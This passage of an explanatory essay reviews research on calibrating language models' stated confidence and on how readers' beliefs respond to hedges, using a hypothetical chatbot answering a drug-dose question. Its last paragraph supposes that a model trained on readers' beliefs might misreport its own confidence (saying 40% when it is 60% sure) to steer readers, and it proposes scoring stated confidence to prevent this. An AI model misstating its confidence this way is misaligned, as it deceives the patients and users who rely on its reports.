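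*SpanUQ* (2026), which uses a model's internal activity to estimate its uncertainty about each part of an answer, warns that users who see a few highlighted passages may assume somebody checked the rest. Agreement-based uncertainty is lowest for errors that a model repeats confidently. The paper recommends avoiding designs that imply unmarked text is correct. In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a browser tool that highlights fallacies, one participant raised the same worry about text without highlights.

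Hedging some claims in a chatbot's answer may make the others more believable, but this is still an inference, because Pennycook and colleagues tested separate headlines with warnings from outside fact-checkers. A chatbot's hedge comes from the same source as its claims, so it might make a patient doubt the whole answer, or it might make the chatbot seem candid and increase her trust in the dose. Nahar and colleagues put their warning beside every answer, so their experiments don't settle the question. Labelling claims that have passed a check, as well as doubtful ones, worked for headlines. It might also let the patient see that nobody has checked the dose.

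### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence figures itself. Many models learn to reason from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this can make calibration worse, because a confident error and a cautious wrong guess get the same reward. A method called RLCR adds the Brier score. With confidence $c$ and correctness $y$, such a reward can take the form

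$$\text{reward} = y - (c - y)^2$$

A wrong dose stated with 95% confidence would get a score of −0.90, while the same dose stated with 30% confidence would get −0.09. Another method, DCPO, trains the reasoning and the confidence figure separately because improving one can interfere with the other.

*LoVeC* (2025) extends this kind of training to long answers by teaching a model to attach a confidence score to each statement. The training rewards low scores on false statements but doesn't penalise the statements themselves, so a false dose with a low score would count as a success. The reward depends on whether each statement is true and how confident the model is, and doesn't account for what a patient believes after reading the whole answer.

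*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how confident a statement sounds to different readers, compares that with how often such statements are true, and rewrites the statement with a better hedge. For example, if an answer sounds 90% certain but answers in its group are right 60% of the time, the method might add "probably". This improved calibration by up to 58% on question-answering tests with five open models.

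The readers in that evaluation were language models, which may interpret hedges differently from people. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models rate a speaker as less certain when the models judge the statement to be false. For the word "possible", the gap between true and false statements reached 49.5 percentage points. A model that can state beldoprin's real limit might therefore underestimate how convincing "possibly 80 mg" sounds to a patient.

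### Calibrating what readers believe

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if the people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if patients are 70% sure of certain doses after reading the chatbot's answers, about 70% of those doses should be right. This is *reader calibration*, and a model can fail at it even if every confidence figure it states is accurate.

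To train a model this way, Band's team began with trivia questions whose answers they knew and turned each into a request for a paragraph. They sampled eight paragraphs per request and had another model summarise them, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to imitate the summaries.

The team then trained it further with rewards based on a simulated reader. The model wrote a paragraph, and the simulated reader listed the possible answers to the original question and gave each a probability. The reward was essentially

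$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is the paragraph, and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer $y$. On average, this reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

The resulting paragraphs contain many explicit estimates. One gives HEXA, the right answer, a 70% chance of being the gene most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, and gives another gene 30%. The team calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using readers' forecasts instead of the model's own confidence. The model had much lower calibration error than one trained only for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers of trivia answers and simulated readers of science and biomedical answers.

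In principle, this reward can reflect belief uplift, because the reader's forecast depends on the whole paragraph. Suppose that, whichever dose a chatbot states, readers think it has a 50% chance of being right when they see it alone and a 94% chance when they also see five details. The table gives the average reward if the reader forecasts only whether the stated dose is right.

| Share of doses that are right | Dose alone | Dose with five details |
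|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.69 | −1.16 |
| 95% | −0.69 | −0.20 |

The details raise the reward for a chatbot that is more than about 77% accurate and lower it for one that is less accurate. Unlike a penalty that applies only to errors, this reward includes the benefit of believing true claims, so it could achieve much of the effect of a context weight without a separate formula.

### What the readers would have to do differently

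The experiment by Band and colleagues could hardly have detected belief uplift, because they told readers to interpret the paragraphs literally and to ignore what they already knew about the answers. They also selected 15 annotators from 117 candidates by testing whether the candidates' readings matched the expected ones, and later dropped five who often disagreed with a language model.

These choices make sense for checking whether readers can extract a stated probability. But if readers must treat a dose stated without hedges as 100% certain, accurate details such as the tablets' colour can't make them more certain. Nearly all the readers' forecasts for paragraphs without hedges matched the 100% the team had assumed. A patient reading normally might doubt the dose at first and lose those doubts as she recognises other details, which is how the dressing-up effect works.

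To capture belief uplift, the training would need forecasts from people who can use their own knowledge and form their own opinion of the chatbot. Some would see only the central claim with its hedge, and others would see the full answer. Without the first group, researchers could detect that readers were overconfident but not whether the surrounding detail caused it. The questions would also have to include claims that readers can't check, such as drug doses, because readers must rely on the source for those.

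The simulated reader would then have to learn from these human forecasts. Band and colleagues trained theirs on forecasts from a language model told to avoid using background knowledge. Even with literal reading, human and model forecasts for the calibrated paragraphs correlated at only 0.63. If the simulated reader ignored the colour of the tablets when judging the dose, training would not teach the model to account for the colour's effect on patients.

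The calibrated paragraphs would be worth testing because many mix uncertain specifics with confident generalities. One gives a 75% chance that a book is *Treasure Island*, then expresses certainty that generations of readers have come to love the tale. Readers can easily accept the second claim, so it might make the model seem more reliable and lead them to put more than 75% confidence in the first.

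Training on readers' actual beliefs could also lead a model to misstate its confidence. Suppose a chatbot is 60% confident in a dose, but the accurate details around it make patients who read "60%" feel 80% sure. The model could bring them back to 60% by stating "40%", which would improve their calibration but misreport its own confidence. A developer could prevent this by also scoring the stated confidence for each claim. The model would then have to correct readers' overconfidence another way, such as by telling patients that the accurate details are no evidence for the dose.
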